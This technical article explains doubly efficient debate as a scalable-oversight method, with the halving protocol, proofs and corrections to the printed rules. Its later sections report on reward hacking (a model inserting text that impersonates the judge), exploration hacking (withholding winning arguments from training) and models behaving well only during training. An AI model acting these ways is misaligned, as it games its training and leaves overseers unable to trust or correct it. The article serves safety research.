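# Doubly efficient debate with a deterministic oracle: the main theorems and their proofs

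## Background: long computations, human judgement and debate

Doubly efficient debate is a way to check a long piece of work with very little human effort. Two AI systems argue over whether the work leads to the answer yes or no, and a judge settles the argument by checking one small part of the work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, all at Google DeepMind, introduced the model and proved its main theorems in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which they released in November 2023 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024.

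The simplest theorems assume that a person always gives the same answer to the same question. If a careful person could have checked the work step by step, the judge needs to ask a person only one question about it, however many steps it has. The debater on the correct side can win with about as much computing as the work itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is called "doubly" efficient because it is efficient for both the judge and the debater who is right.

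### The cost of checking everything

The paper's motivating example is a contract that a language model has drafted. Deciding whether a clause is right requires human judgement, in the worst case a court's, and a small mistake can be expensive. According to the ABA Journal's *Question of the Week*, a punctuation error in the US tariff act of 1872 cost the government more than $40 million in current dollars, and a Maine dairy company settled a dispute involving an Oxford comma for $5 million.

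Reading only some of the clauses is therefore risky, and reading all of them is expensive. For *CUAD*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) assembled 510 commercial contracts in which law students and lawyers had marked the important clauses. Reviewers went over each of the 9,283 pages at least four times, at five to ten minutes a page. The researchers valued this time at $500 an hour, which puts the dataset at more than $2 million and one reading of one page at between $40 and $85. For *AGB-DE*, Braun and Matthes (2024) took 3,764 clauses from 93 German consumer contracts and had five consumer-protection lawyers judge, yes or no, whether a consumer could successfully challenge each clause in court. Collecting and judging the clauses cost about 110,000 euros, and for most clauses the budget covered only one lawyer's opinion. A developer who trains a model to draft contracts would need verdicts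 like these for every practice draft.

Software companies already have this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Ten months later, their output had roughly doubled, and each human reviewer was handling about twice as many code changes. A growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, so the lighter checking did no visible harm in that period, but human attention did not grow with output.

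Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, therefore try to save human time, and ask how few human judgements are enough to settle whether a long piece of work is right. Random spot checks do badly when a single flaw makes the whole work wrong. If one clause in a thousand is bad, a reviewer who reads ten clauses at random has a one in a hundred chance of finding it. Debate is meant to do better by giving somebody a reason to look for the flaw and point to it.

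### A machine that checks eight clauses

The theorems cover any procedure that an idealised computer could carry out, but a small example is enough to show the parts. Consider a machine M that goes through the eight clauses of a contract in order. For each clause, M sends a human reviewer the question "is this clause sound?" and adds one to a count if the answer is yes. After the last clause, M accepts the contract if the count is eight and rejects it otherwise. Suppose the reviewer's true answer is yes for every clause except clause 6.

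| Step (one clause each) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's true answer | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Count after the step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The count stops at seven, so M rejects the contract. If x is the contract, M(x) = 1 means that M accepts it and M(x) = 0 means that M rejects it, so here M(x) = 0.

The formal model of such a machine goes back to Alan Turing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* entry describes a Turing machine as having a tape of squares that serves as its memory, a head that sits on one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. In one *step* the machine reads the symbol under the head, writes a symbol in its place, moves the head one square and enters its next state. A real Turing machine would need many of these steps to copy a clause into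 a question and update a count. The example counts all the work on a clause as one step, so the run has T = 8 steps, where T is the usual letter for the length of a computation.

A *configuration* is a full snapshot of the machine at one moment, consisting of the tape contents, the head position and the internal state. The contract never changes during the run, so the snapshot in the example reduces to two numbers, the next clause and the count so far. After five steps it is "next clause 6, count 5". Anyone who has the contract and this snapshot can continue the computation without knowing how the first five steps went.

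A *transcript* is a record of what the machine writes at every step. The transcript of the example is the bottom row of the table: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7. In the formal definition each entry is a single bit, but the example uses whole counts. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) numbers the entries from 1 to T and takes the last one to be the machine's output. In the example, the machine accepts if the last count is 8 and rejects if it is less. For a language model that follows written instructions, the transcript is the text it produces along the way.

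The two records differ in size. A machine with a million bits of memory has configurations a million bits long, but each entry in its transcript is one bit. The transcript has an entry for every step, so a long run with a small memory has a long transcript and short configurations. Each of the two main protocols for the deterministic case relies on one of these records.

Theorists describe the length of a computation by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, usually written n. A procedure takes *polynomial* time if some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, bounds the number of steps up to a constant factor, and *exponential* time if the number grows like 2ⁿ. The contracts that Braun and Matthes collected have 40 clauses on average. Judging each clause once takes 40 judgements, and comparing every pair of clauses for contradictions takes another 780. Both numbers grow polynomially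 with the number of clauses. Examining every possible combination of clauses would mean examining 2⁴⁰ of them, about 1.1 trillion, and a forty-first clause would double the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* entry calls polynomial time the current standard for feasibility. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out to check work of polynomial length, whereas the original debate proposal of 2018, by Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, relied on debaters with unlimited computing power.

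### Human judgement as an oracle

The reviewer's judgement is the only part of the example that M cannot compute itself. Complexity theory models such a part as an *oracle*, a black box that answers any query in a single step. The machine receives only the answer, without reasons, and there is no program inside the box for it to inspect. Formally, an oracle O is a function that takes a string of l bits and returns one bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the example, the string is the text of a clause together with the question of whether it is sound.

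Brown-Cohen and colleagues let O stand for human judgement, along with any other outside information a model may receive, such as search results or sensor readings. M stands for a set of instructions in ordinary language. One example is a plan for reviewing the research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Part of the plan is calculation, such as fitting a statistical model to the results. The plan also excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, and M has to query the oracle there because people have to judge whether a flaw is clear. Each query counts as one step of computation, even if a person would need ten minutes to answer it. Human effort is measured separately in the theorems, by the number of queries.

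The deterministic theorems assume that the same query always gets the same answer. M(x) therefore has a single value, and each transcript entry has one correct value given the earlier entries, so a claim that an entry is wrong can be checked. Human reviewers are less consistent. When two of Braun and Matthes's lawyers first judged the same small set of clauses, they agreed in 76% of cases. All the disagreements were about how to read a law or a court ruling, and many involved terms that legislators had deliberately left vague, such as "unreasonably long" payment deadlines. The lawyers then wrote down agreed interpretations and a rule that doubtful cases should be read in the consumer's favour. Such conventions bring a panel of people closer to a deterministic oracle, but the oracle remains an idealisation.

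The choice of oracle also determines which problem M solves. Theorists represent a yes-or-no problem as the set of inputs, written as strings of symbols, for which the answer is yes. They call this set a *language*. For example, the language of prime numbers contains the string "7" but not "8". The language in the running example contains every eight-clause contract in which the oracle approves all eight clauses, so it does not contain the contract in the table. A machine *decides* a language if it outputs 1 for every string in the set and 0 for every other string. Replacing the consumer lawyers with a company's own lawyers may add some contracts to the language and remove others. A theorem about M can therefore guarantee only the verdict that this particular oracle implies. Considering only yes-or-no problems is a minor restriction, since standard techniques build up a longer answer from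 a series of yes-or-no questions.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement as a black-box oracle, and they start from the same definition.

### The debate game

A debate has two debaters, A and B, and a judge V. All three know the input x and the procedure M. A argues that M(x) = 1 and B argues that M(x) = 0. The debaters exchange messages in rounds, and each message may depend on all earlier messages. At the end the judge applies fixed rules and outputs 1 if A wins or 0 if B wins, so the game is zero-sum. In the running example B is right, and A can win only if the judge accepts a count of seven as eight.

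Debate is set up as a game so that AI systems can learn to play it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare it with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself. Anyone can work out from the final board who has won, even though no human player could have told AlphaZero which moves to make. A debate protocol, meaning the rules for what the debaters send and what the judge checks, is meant to provide an equally easy way of finding the winner when the subject is a contract or a research plan. Whether the game rewards telling the truth depends on those rules.

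The judge and the human reviewer are separate, though easy to confuse. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the judge in this theory is an efficient algorithm that needs a few human judgements. The judge reads messages, compares entries and follows the rules, and it asks a person only when the rules require it.

All three parties may query the oracle O, but only the judge's queries go to a person. When the judge queries O about clause 6, someone reads the clause and answers, which takes minutes and costs money. A debater is a trained model, and it instead predicts what the person would answer, using what it learned in its original training or in earlier debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count only the judge's queries as human effort. Each prediction uses computing time, but a debater can make millions of them without adding to the human work.

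This accounting applies to training, where A and B learn from the judge's rulings. Once the models are in use, the debate still runs but no person takes part, and users trust A's answer unless B points out a flaw. In the theorems, the debaters and the judge consult the same function O, so the theorems assume that a debater's prediction always matches the answer the person would have given.

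## What a doubly efficient debate protocol must guarantee

A debate helps a judge only if its rules favour the debater who is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this requirement as Definition 4.1 of their paper, and each of their theorems shows that a particular set of rules meets it within particular resource limits.

### Definition 4.1

Let c and s be two numbers with 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0. A *(P_time, V_time, q)-debate protocol* consists of three programs, A, B and V, which all have access to the oracle O. A and B each run in time P_time. V runs in time V_time and makes q oracle queries. The protocol decides a language L with *completeness* c and *soundness* s if it meets two conditions for every input x:

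- Completeness: if x is in L, then for every program B′ in the place of B, with no limit on its running time, V outputs 1 with probability at least c in the debate between A and B′.
- Soundness: if x is not in L, then for every program A′ in the place of A, with no limit on its running time, V outputs 1 with probability at most s in the debate between A′ and B.

The prime marks an opponent who may ignore the prescribed strategy. An input is in L exactly when M accepts it, so completeness applies when A is right and soundness applies when B is right. The contract with the bad sixth clause is not in L, so only soundness applies to it. Even if A′ sends a forged count of eight or a long argument that clause 6 is harmless, B must still be able to make the judge output 0.

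If the oracle and the programs are deterministic, the same two debaters always exchange the same messages on a given input and get the same verdict, so the probability that V outputs 1 is either 0 or 1. Since c is more than one half and s is less than one half, a probability of at least c must be 1, and a probability of at most s must be 0. A protocol with c = 1 and s = 0 *deterministically decides* L. An opponent who tosses coins also loses, because each outcome of the tosses gives a deterministic opponent, and every deterministic opponent loses.

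For random human judgements, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove only c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, so the judge has to repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. A debater who wins each debate with probability 3/5 wins most of 101 debates about 98% of the time, but 101 debates take 101 times as much work as one.

### The honest strategy comes before the opponent

Definition 4.1 quantifies over the programs A, B and V first, then the input, then the opponent. A single strategy for A must therefore beat every opponent B′ on every input in L.

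The reverse order, in which each opponent only has to lose to some strategy, would be too weak. Suppose both debaters send one bit at the same time, which the model allows, and the judge declares A the winner if the bits match. For every B′ there is an A that sends the same bit, and for every A′ there is a B that sends the opposite bit. Under the reverse order, this protocol would therefore decide every language, even though the judge never looks at x. Under the actual definition it decides none, because no single A can match both the B′ that sends 0 and the B′ that sends 1.

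The opponent may know the honest strategy in full, since some of the programs B′ simulate A to predict everything it will send, then search all possible replies for one that wins. The honest debater has to withstand this within P_time. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the aim as making it harder to lie than to refute a lie. An opponent with unlimited time still can't change the oracle's answers or the judge's rules, so the honest debater's advantage has to come from those.

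Some later protocols give up part of this. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the strong order when A is right. When B is right, A′ commits to a strategy first and B's reply depends on it, because the proof constructs B by playing A′ repeatedly against itself. The soundness guarantee also holds only on average over the inputs. Li and colleagues designed a protocol in 2026 that restores both the strong order and the guarantee for every input. They argue that training is much more stable when one strategy is best against every opponent (a *dominant* strategy). In the deterministic version of Definition 4.1, honest play is dominant for the debater who is right, because it always wins.

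### Two honest strategies

The definition gives each side one honest strategy, which needs to win only when that side is right. If both debaters follow their honest strategies, the verdict is correct on every input, because the opponents that the correct side's strategy must beat include the other side's honest strategy.

If the debater who is right does not follow the prescribed strategy, the judge may reach any verdict. Suppose A′ claims a count of eight, and B′ objects to clause 2 when the flaw is in clause 6. The judge asks a person about clause 2, learns that it is sound, and accepts a bad contract without breaking any rule. The guarantee therefore depends on one debater being honest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) say this may be unrealistic.

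Here, "honest" means only that a debater plays the prescribed strategy on the correct side. The model does not assume that a debater will report O's answers truthfully.

### Three costs and their targets

Definition 4.1 doesn't limit P_time, V_time or q, so a protocol can satisfy it even when these values are impractically large. *Doubly efficient* debate adds a target for each value.

| Cost | What it measures | Target |
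|---|---|---|
| P_time | Computing time of the honest debater over the whole debate | Polynomial in the input length n |
| V_time | Time the judge spends reading messages and applying the rules | Linear in the query length l, and at most linear in n |
| q | Questions the judge puts to a person | Less than linear, ideally a constant |

No target applies to the dishonest debater, whose time does not count.

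Earlier debate theory put no limit on the honest debater's running time, and a polynomial limit is still loose. If M takes T = 1 million steps, a debater who needs T² steps needs a trillion, which is polynomial but impractical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also informally state a stricter aim, that arguing for the right answer should take little more effort than finding it. In their deterministic theorems, the honest debater runs in O(T log T) time, meaning at most a constant multiple of T log T. (This O is unrelated to the oracle O.) When T is a million, T log T is about 20 million.

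The judge's target follows from what the judge has to do. Writing out a question of l bits takes about l steps, and reading the input once takes about n, so a judge with time below n cannot read the whole contract. With a constant q, a contract with 4,000 clauses needs no more human answers than one with 40.

A protocol with a low q can still require a lot of computation. Li and colleagues study arguments in which each claim rests on several sub-claims, which rest on further sub-claims. They note that the doubly efficient protocol could settle such an argument with a single oracle query, but only by working through the whole tree of sub-claims. With ten sub-claims per claim and six levels, the bottom level has a million sub-claims.

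Human effort can also be measured by the number of places in the debate's record that the judge has to look at. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that O(log n) places are enough for every problem that debate can decide. Under Definition 4.1, reading the record counts towards V_time, and only oracle queries count towards q.

### Schemes that fall short

Simpler ways of judging show why both the conditions and the cost targets are necessary.

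| Judge's rule | Honest debater's work | Oracle queries | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run M and ignore the debaters | None | Up to T | Judge's time and query targets |
| Believe A | None | 0 | Soundness |
| Toss a coin | None | 0 | Completeness and soundness |
| Ask about one clause at random | None | 1 | Soundness |
| Rule for B only if B names a factor of a number | Exponential | 0 | Honest debater's target |

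A judge who runs M always reaches the correct verdict, so this scheme satisfies Definition 4.1 with c = 1 and s = 0. But it needs eight questions for the eight-clause contract, so it saves no human effort.

If V always believes A, it satisfies completeness because A wins whenever A is right. But it violates soundness, because it also outputs 1 with probability 1 when A is wrong, where soundness allows at most s. If V always believes B, it never outputs 1, so it violates completeness. If V tosses a fair coin, it outputs 1 with probability 1/2 on every input, which violates both conditions because c > 1/2 > s.

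If the judge asks about one random clause and accepts whenever that clause is sound, the judge accepts the example contract with probability 7/8. A judge who asks about four different clauses still misses clause 6 half the time, which is too often, so the judge must ask about five. For longer contracts with one bad clause, the judge has to check more than half the clauses, so q grows in proportion to the length of the contract.

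In the last scheme, A claims that a number x is prime. The judge rules for B if B names a factor of x other than 1 and x, and for A otherwise. A prime number has no such factor and every composite number has one, so the right side can always win, which gives c = 1 and s = 0. The judge performs only one division.

B may have too much work to do. Computers can quickly tell that a number is composite without finding a factor, but nobody has published a method for ordinary computers that finds factors in polynomial time. An honest B trying every candidate up to the square root of a 2,048-bit number may need about 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions. A′ can call a composite number prime without doing any computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a similar example, which they credit to Beth Barnes, to show how a dishonest debater can exploit a problem that both sides know how to answer.

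### The same requirement as a zero-sum game

In Appendix C, Brown-Cohen and colleagues restate the definition in terms of game theory. For each input x, the judge's rules define a game G(V, x). The first player chooses a program A and the second a program B. The first player's payoff is the probability that V outputs 1, and the second player's is one minus that probability. Subtracting one half from each payoff makes the game zero-sum.

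If x is in L, the first player has a strategy that runs in time P_time and guarantees a payoff of at least c. If x is not in L, the second player has a strategy that runs in time P_time and guarantees a payoff of at least 1 − s. In the deterministic case, both guaranteed payoffs are 1, the highest possible.

An *equilibrium* of G(V, x) is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. A debater who is right but receives less than 1 can always gain by switching to the honest strategy, so every equilibrium produces the correct verdict. This still holds if both players have limited computing power, provided the honest strategy remains among their options.

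The printed restatement needs one correction. It introduces an input x before asserting that a fast strategy exists, so it could be read as allowing a different strategy for each input. On that reading, the factor-naming scheme would be efficient, because for every composite number there is a fast program with one of its factors already written into it. Definition 4.1 rules out this reading by requiring B to be a single program that works on every input outside L.

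In the later work on prover-estimator debate, a protocol succeeds if every equilibrium leads A to answer almost all questions correctly. In that game, A first chooses which answer to defend, whereas in the 2023 game A always argues for yes. When the right answer in the 2023 game is no, every strategy of A loses to an honest B, and A has no reason to prefer one losing strategy to another.

### Training on the game

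Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that A and B train by playing this game against each other. People answer q queries in every debate, so the total human work grows with the number of debates. Braun and Matthes's German contract clauses cost about 29 euros each to collect and judge. At that price, checking every clause of 10,000 practice contracts with 40 clauses each would cost about 12 million euros, while answering one query per contract would cost about 290,000 euros.

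The theorems prove that a winning strategy that takes little compute exists, but not that training will find it. According to the 2024 version of the paper, if training succeeds, the result should be a model that can argue honestly for the correct answer. Finding good strategies in a very large game is a separate research problem, which *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) studies.

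There is some experimental evidence that debate training can work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model called Alice solved problems, a model called Bob criticised the solutions, and a language model acted as judge. Alice's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher than when she trained with the judge alone, which closed roughly 45% of the gap to training on automatically checked answers. Her accuracy also held up as training continued. Without Bob, Alice learned tricks such as inserting text that impersonated the judge. In one version, Bob's criticism was free text of up to 100 words, with no proof that it would work as a strategy, so the experiment supports debate training in general more than it supports these theorems.

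The experimenters also had to work out when learning had stabilized. A steady win rate was weak evidence, because Alice and Bob could both keep changing without either gaining on the other. The experimenters therefore tested each version of a player against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, split the missing argument into separate claims. A proof can show that efficient models in equilibrium exist. Developers must then show that training has converged, and that it has converged close to an equilibrium of the whole game. Ordinary training might get stuck at a strategy that small changes cannot improve, even though larger ones could. A capable model might also avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training does not reinforce them, which researchers call *exploration hacking*.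 One proposed check is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues call it a major gap that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

### Using the trained models

In the theorems, a false objection fails because the judge can query the oracle about the disputed step. Once the models are in use, no person answers such queries, so users depend on B having learned to object when, and only when, an answer is wrong.

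B's behaviour in training may not carry over to new kinds of questions, and a model might behave well only while it is in training. Buhl and colleagues would therefore keep training the models after deployment. Every answer would go through a debate before a simulated human judge, and the developers would regularly retrain the models on the results. Buhl and colleagues restrict this plan to settings where a few wrong answers cannot do serious harm, because retraining corrects a mistake only after the model has made it.

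## The halving protocol for computations in bounded space

Theorem 5.1 covers machines whose memory is much smaller than their running time. If an oracle machine M decides a language L in T steps with S symbols of memory, then some (O(T log T), O(S log T), O(1))-debate protocol deterministically decides L. The three entries bound the honest debater's time, the judge's time and the number of oracle queries, which never needs to exceed one.

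In this protocol the judge reads every message, and there is one copy of each debater. The theorem does not require cross-examination, a stronger form of debate in which the judge may read selected parts of the debate and the parties may question separate copies of the debaters.

The protocol is a binary search for a wrong step. A claims that M gets from its starting configuration to an accepting one in T steps. A then states M's configuration halfway through, and B says which half of the run is wrong. They repeat this on the half B picked until one step is left, which the judge checks.

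Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that many classical results about limited memory use the same idea. In the usual form, given in the lecture notes *In and around PSPACE*, one configuration leads to another in t steps exactly when some middle configuration splits the run into two runs of t/2 steps. An algorithm working alone has to try every possible middle configuration and check both halves. In a debate, nobody has to search, because A supplies the middle configuration and B picks which half to check.

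### The rules

The parties must agree on the starting and final configurations before they begin. The starting configuration has the input x on the tape, the head on the first square and the machine in its initial state. M may have many accepting configurations, with different contents left on the tape. The standard remedy, which *In and around PSPACE* also uses, is to have M clear its tape and reset its head before it accepts, so that every accepting run ends in the same configuration. Clearing S squares takes O(S) extra steps, which is at most a constant multiple of T because M visits at most one new square per step.

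It also helps if T is a power of two, so that every stretch divides evenly. Rounding T up to the next power of two increases it by less than a factor of two, and a machine that finishes early can repeat its last configuration for the remaining steps.

At any point in the debate, the dispute is about one stretch of the computation, which has a start configuration, an end configuration and a length t. A's claim is that M gets from the start to the end in exactly t steps. The first stretch runs from the starting configuration to the accepting one and has length T. Each round then goes as follows:

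1. A states a middle configuration. An honest A states the one that M reaches t/2 steps after the start.
2. B names the half that is wrong, either from the start to the middle or from the middle to the end.
3. The half that B named becomes the new stretch, with length t/2.

When t = 1, the judge runs one step of M from the start configuration. If the step is an oracle query, the judge asks a person for the answer. The judge outputs 1 if the result matches the end configuration and 0 otherwise.

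The judge also rules against A if a message is not a well-formed configuration, for example because it has two heads or takes up more than S squares. Without a length limit, an opponent with unlimited time could send messages too long for the judge to read.

In each round, A has to state the count at the midpoint before B picks a half. Suppose a contract has two clauses, the first bad and the second sound, and A′ claims that the count of sound clauses ends at 2. If B had to pick first and picked clause 1, A′ could say that the count after clause 1 is 0. If B picked clause 2, A′ could say that it is 1. Either way, the half B picked would be correct and A′ would win. When A′ has to commit first, B can pick the half that contains the false step.

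### The eight-clause contract

In the running example, clause 6 is bad, so the true final count is 7, but A′ claims it is 8. The only accepting configuration is "next clause 9, count 8". Here is one way the debate can go.

| Disputed steps | A′ states | True count there | B accuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | Count 4 after step 4 | 4 | Second half |
| 4 to 8 | Count 6 after step 6 | 5 | First half |
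| 4 to 6 | Count 5 after step 5 | 5 | Second half |
| 5 to 6 | (Judge checks) | | |

In the first round, A′ truthfully says that the count is 4 after clause 4. B knows this is correct, so the error must be in the second half. In the next round, A′ says that the count is 6 after clause 6. This is consistent with the last two clauses, which are both sound and take the count from 6 to 8, but clauses 5 and 6 can only take it from 4 to 5. B therefore challenges the first half of that stretch.

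One more round leaves only the step from "next clause 6, count 5" to "next clause 7, count 6". The judge asks a person whether clause 6 is sound. The person says no, so the count should have stayed at 5. The judge therefore outputs 0, and nobody has to look at the other seven clauses.

A′ can choose where to hide the error. For example, it might claim in the first round that the count after step 4 is 5. B would challenge the first half, because four clauses cannot bring the count to 5. If A′ then truthfully gives a count of 2 after step 2 and 3 after step 3, the dispute ends at clause 4, where the count supposedly goes from 3 to 5. The judge can reject this without asking anyone, because one clause adds at most 1 to the count.

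### Proof that the correct side wins

Let C₀, C₁, …, C_T be the configurations that M really passes through on input x. Because the oracle is deterministic, there is only one such sequence.

**Soundness.** Suppose M(x) = 0. If M gets from the start of a stretch to the middle in t/2 steps, and from the middle to the end in another t/2, then it gets from start to end in t steps. So if A′'s claim about a stretch is false, at least one of the two claims about its halves is false, whatever middle configuration A′ picks.

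B finds a false half by running M for t/2 steps from the start of the stretch. If the result differs from the middle configuration that A′ stated, B accuses the first half. If it matches, the first half is correct, so the second half is false and B accuses it.

With this rule, every round begins with a stretch whose start configuration is the true one at that time and whose end configuration is not. This holds in the first round because the debate starts from C₀, and C_T differs from the accepting configuration since M does not accept. If A′ states a false middle configuration, B chooses the first half, which keeps the true start and ends at the false middle. If A′ states the true middle configuration, B chooses the second half, which starts at the true middle and keeps the false end.

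After log₂ T rounds, one step is left. It starts at a true configuration Cᵢ, but its claimed end is not Cᵢ₊₁. The judge computes Cᵢ₊₁ from Cᵢ, finds that it differs from the claimed end, and outputs 0. This argument holds however much computing power A′ has, because A′ can choose which step is false but cannot make every step true.

**Completeness.** Suppose M(x) = 1. The first stretch then has a true start and a true end. An honest A always states the true middle configuration, so both halves again have true starts and true ends, and it makes no difference which one B′ accuses. The last stretch runs from Cᵢ to Cᵢ₊₁ for some i. The judge confirms the step and outputs 1. ∎

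A has to compute each middle configuration correctly even when M accepts. If A gives a wrong one for a true claim, B can accuse the first half and win.

In the paper's proof, B simulates both halves, starting the second from the middle configuration that A′ stated. That also works, but the rule above is simpler, saves time, and has B simulate only the real run. A middle configuration invented by A′ may contain clauses or questions that never come up in the real run, and B would have to predict human answers to them to simulate from it. Under the rule above, the judge's question also comes from a true configuration, so M itself would have asked it.

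### Corrections to the printed protocol

The rules above differ from those Brown-Cohen and colleagues printed in 2023, which the 2024 conference version repeats. Implementing the printed rules literally would give wrong verdicts, even on very small contracts. Each example below restores one printed rule and leaves the others corrected.

In the printed protocol, B sends 1 to say that the first half is wrong and 0 to say that the second half is wrong. Step 1(c) then continues with the second half after a 1 and the first half after a 0, so the protocol always continues with the half that B did not say was wrong.

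Suppose that clause 1 of the two-clause contract is bad and clause 2 is sound. A′ claims a final count of 2 and says that the count after clause 1 is 1. B sends 1 because the count after clause 1 should be 0. Under the printed rule, the judge then checks clause 2, which is sound and takes the count from 1 to 2 as claimed, so the judge accepts a bad contract. Either swapping the two cases in step 1(c) or reversing the meaning of B's bit fixes this.

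In the protocol as printed, the judge checks that "the final two configurations output by A" form one valid step, but these are often not the two ends of the last stretch.

Suppose a contract has four clauses and only the fourth is bad. A′ claims a final count of 4 and truthfully says that the count is 2 after two clauses. B accuses the second half. A′ then truthfully says that the count is 3 after three clauses, and B again accuses the second half. The dispute is now about clause 4, which supposedly takes the count from 3 to 4. But the last two configurations that A′ sent have counts of 2 and 3, so under the printed rule the judge checks clause 3. Clause 3 is sound, so the judge accepts.

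The same rule can also make an honest A lose. If all four clauses are sound and B′ accuses the first half twice, A sends the configuration after step 2 and then the one after step 1. M cannot step from the first of these to the second, since the count would have to fall from 2 to 1. With only two clauses there is a single round, so A sends one configuration and the judge has no pair to compare. The judge should instead compare the start and end of the last stretch, either of which may be a configuration the parties agreed on before the debate.

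The printed protocol specifies where the first stretch starts but not where it ends. If A′ may choose the end, it can choose the state that M reaches. In the eight-clause example, A′ could name "next clause 9, count 7" and then tell the truth in every round. The judge would find a correct step and output 1, even though M rejects the contract.

Agreeing on a single accepting configuration closes this gap. Alternatively, A could state the final configuration in its first message, and the judge could check that it is accepting. This requires one extra message of S symbols.

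The printed proof also refers to the judge rejecting "in Step 3", but the protocol has only two steps. The reference should be to the check in step 2.

These are all errors in how the protocol is written down. The intended argument is sound, and the corrections change the costs by at most a constant factor, so Theorem 5.1 holds as stated. A proof assistant would probably have caught the errors, but the *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, which checks part of the paper in Lean, covers the protocol for random human judgements, not this one.

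An earlier paper, *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017), describes the same kind of search and gets these details right. It presents TrueBit, a system for settling disputes about computations that are too long for a blockchain to run. A "Solver" posts configurations from the disputed stretch, and in the first round these include the final one. A "Challenger" names the earliest posted configuration that is wrong. The search continues between that configuration and the previous posted one. If the first disagreement is at time e, the judges check the step from e − 1 to e.

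### What each party spends

For a computation of T = 2²⁰ steps (about a million) with a memory of S = 10,000 symbols, the debate has 20 rounds, because halving 2²⁰ twenty times leaves one step.

| Party | Work over the whole debate |
|---|---|
| Honest debater | At most 1,048,575 steps of M |
| A | Sends 20 configurations, or 200,000 symbols |
| B | Sends 20 bits |
| Judge | Reads 200,000 symbols and B's 20 bits, then carries out one step |
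| Person | Answers at most one question |

B simulates T/2 steps in the first round, T/4 in the next, and so on down to a single step. The total is T − 1 steps, one fewer than running M once. An honest A simulates the same number, because it needs only the middle configuration of each stretch.

To stay within this total, a debater has to store the start configuration of the current stretch, which takes S symbols. Restarting from C₀ in every round could take close to 20 million steps in this example if the disputed step is near the end. Storing every configuration of the run would avoid the repeated simulation but take about 10 billion symbols.

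The theorem's time bound is O(T log T), although the debater simulates only T − 1 steps, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues count O(log T) time for each step. The simulation has to track the position of M's head, which takes O(log T) bits to write down. They don't count the time spent on messages. A writes S symbols in each round, and B reads them and compares them with its own simulation, which adds O(S log T) time. Since S is at most about T, the total is still O(T log T).

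The judge reads log T configurations of S symbols each, which takes O(S log T) time. Checking the final step takes another O(S) time, because the judge compares two whole configurations. If the step is an oracle query, the query is already on the tape in that step's start configuration, so it is at most S symbols long and the judge only has to copy it.

The protocol reduces human effort for any S, but it saves the judge time only when S log T is well below T. In the example, the judge reads about one symbol for every five steps that M takes. If M used 50,000 symbols of memory, the judge would read a million symbols, or roughly one for every step of M. With a still larger memory, the judge could finish sooner by running M directly, though that might mean asking a person thousands of questions instead of one.

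This also means that Theorem 5.1 does not always meet the target for doubly efficient debate, which is judge time at most linear in the input length n. When the input is part of M's tape, S is at least n, so the bound O(S log T) exceeds the target by at least a factor of log T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the judge's time only as nearly linear in the space used.

For work in ordinary language, S is the length of the notes that someone would need to take over the job halfway. In the review of caffeine studies, the notes would include the studies kept so far, the figures taken from them and the next instruction in the plan. The notes have to be complete, because if A's notes left out a study that a later step depends on, nobody could tell from them what that step should produce. Short notes are enough for some tasks, such as the contract check, which needs only a clause number and a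 count. But if M compares every clause with every earlier one, its notes have to give access to all the clauses it has read.

### Sending less than full configurations

TrueBit is a practical system related to this protocol. Teutsch and Reitwießner credit the idea for their game essentially to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), by those three researchers, considers a client with little computing power that gives the same job to several servers and gets the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest. The three researchers built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs, tested it on live cloud servers and found it practical. In that setting the last step is an instruction that a processor can carry out, whereas the 2023 theorem allows the last step to be a question for a person.

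One design choice is how many parts to cut each stretch into. TrueBit's Solver can post several configurations per round, which shortens the game but increases the total amount of data. If A cuts each stretch into c equal parts, it has to state c − 1 configurations per round, and the number of rounds falls to log T / log c. For the example with T = 2²⁰ and S = 10,000:

| Parts per round | Rounds | Configurations sent | Symbols the judge reads |
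|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | 300,000 |
| 32 | 4 | 124 | 1,240,000 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2,046 | 20,460,000 |

The judge has the least to read when each round cuts the computation in half. Cutting it into more parts makes sense when each round is slow, as on a blockchain, where the network has to record every message before the debate can continue.

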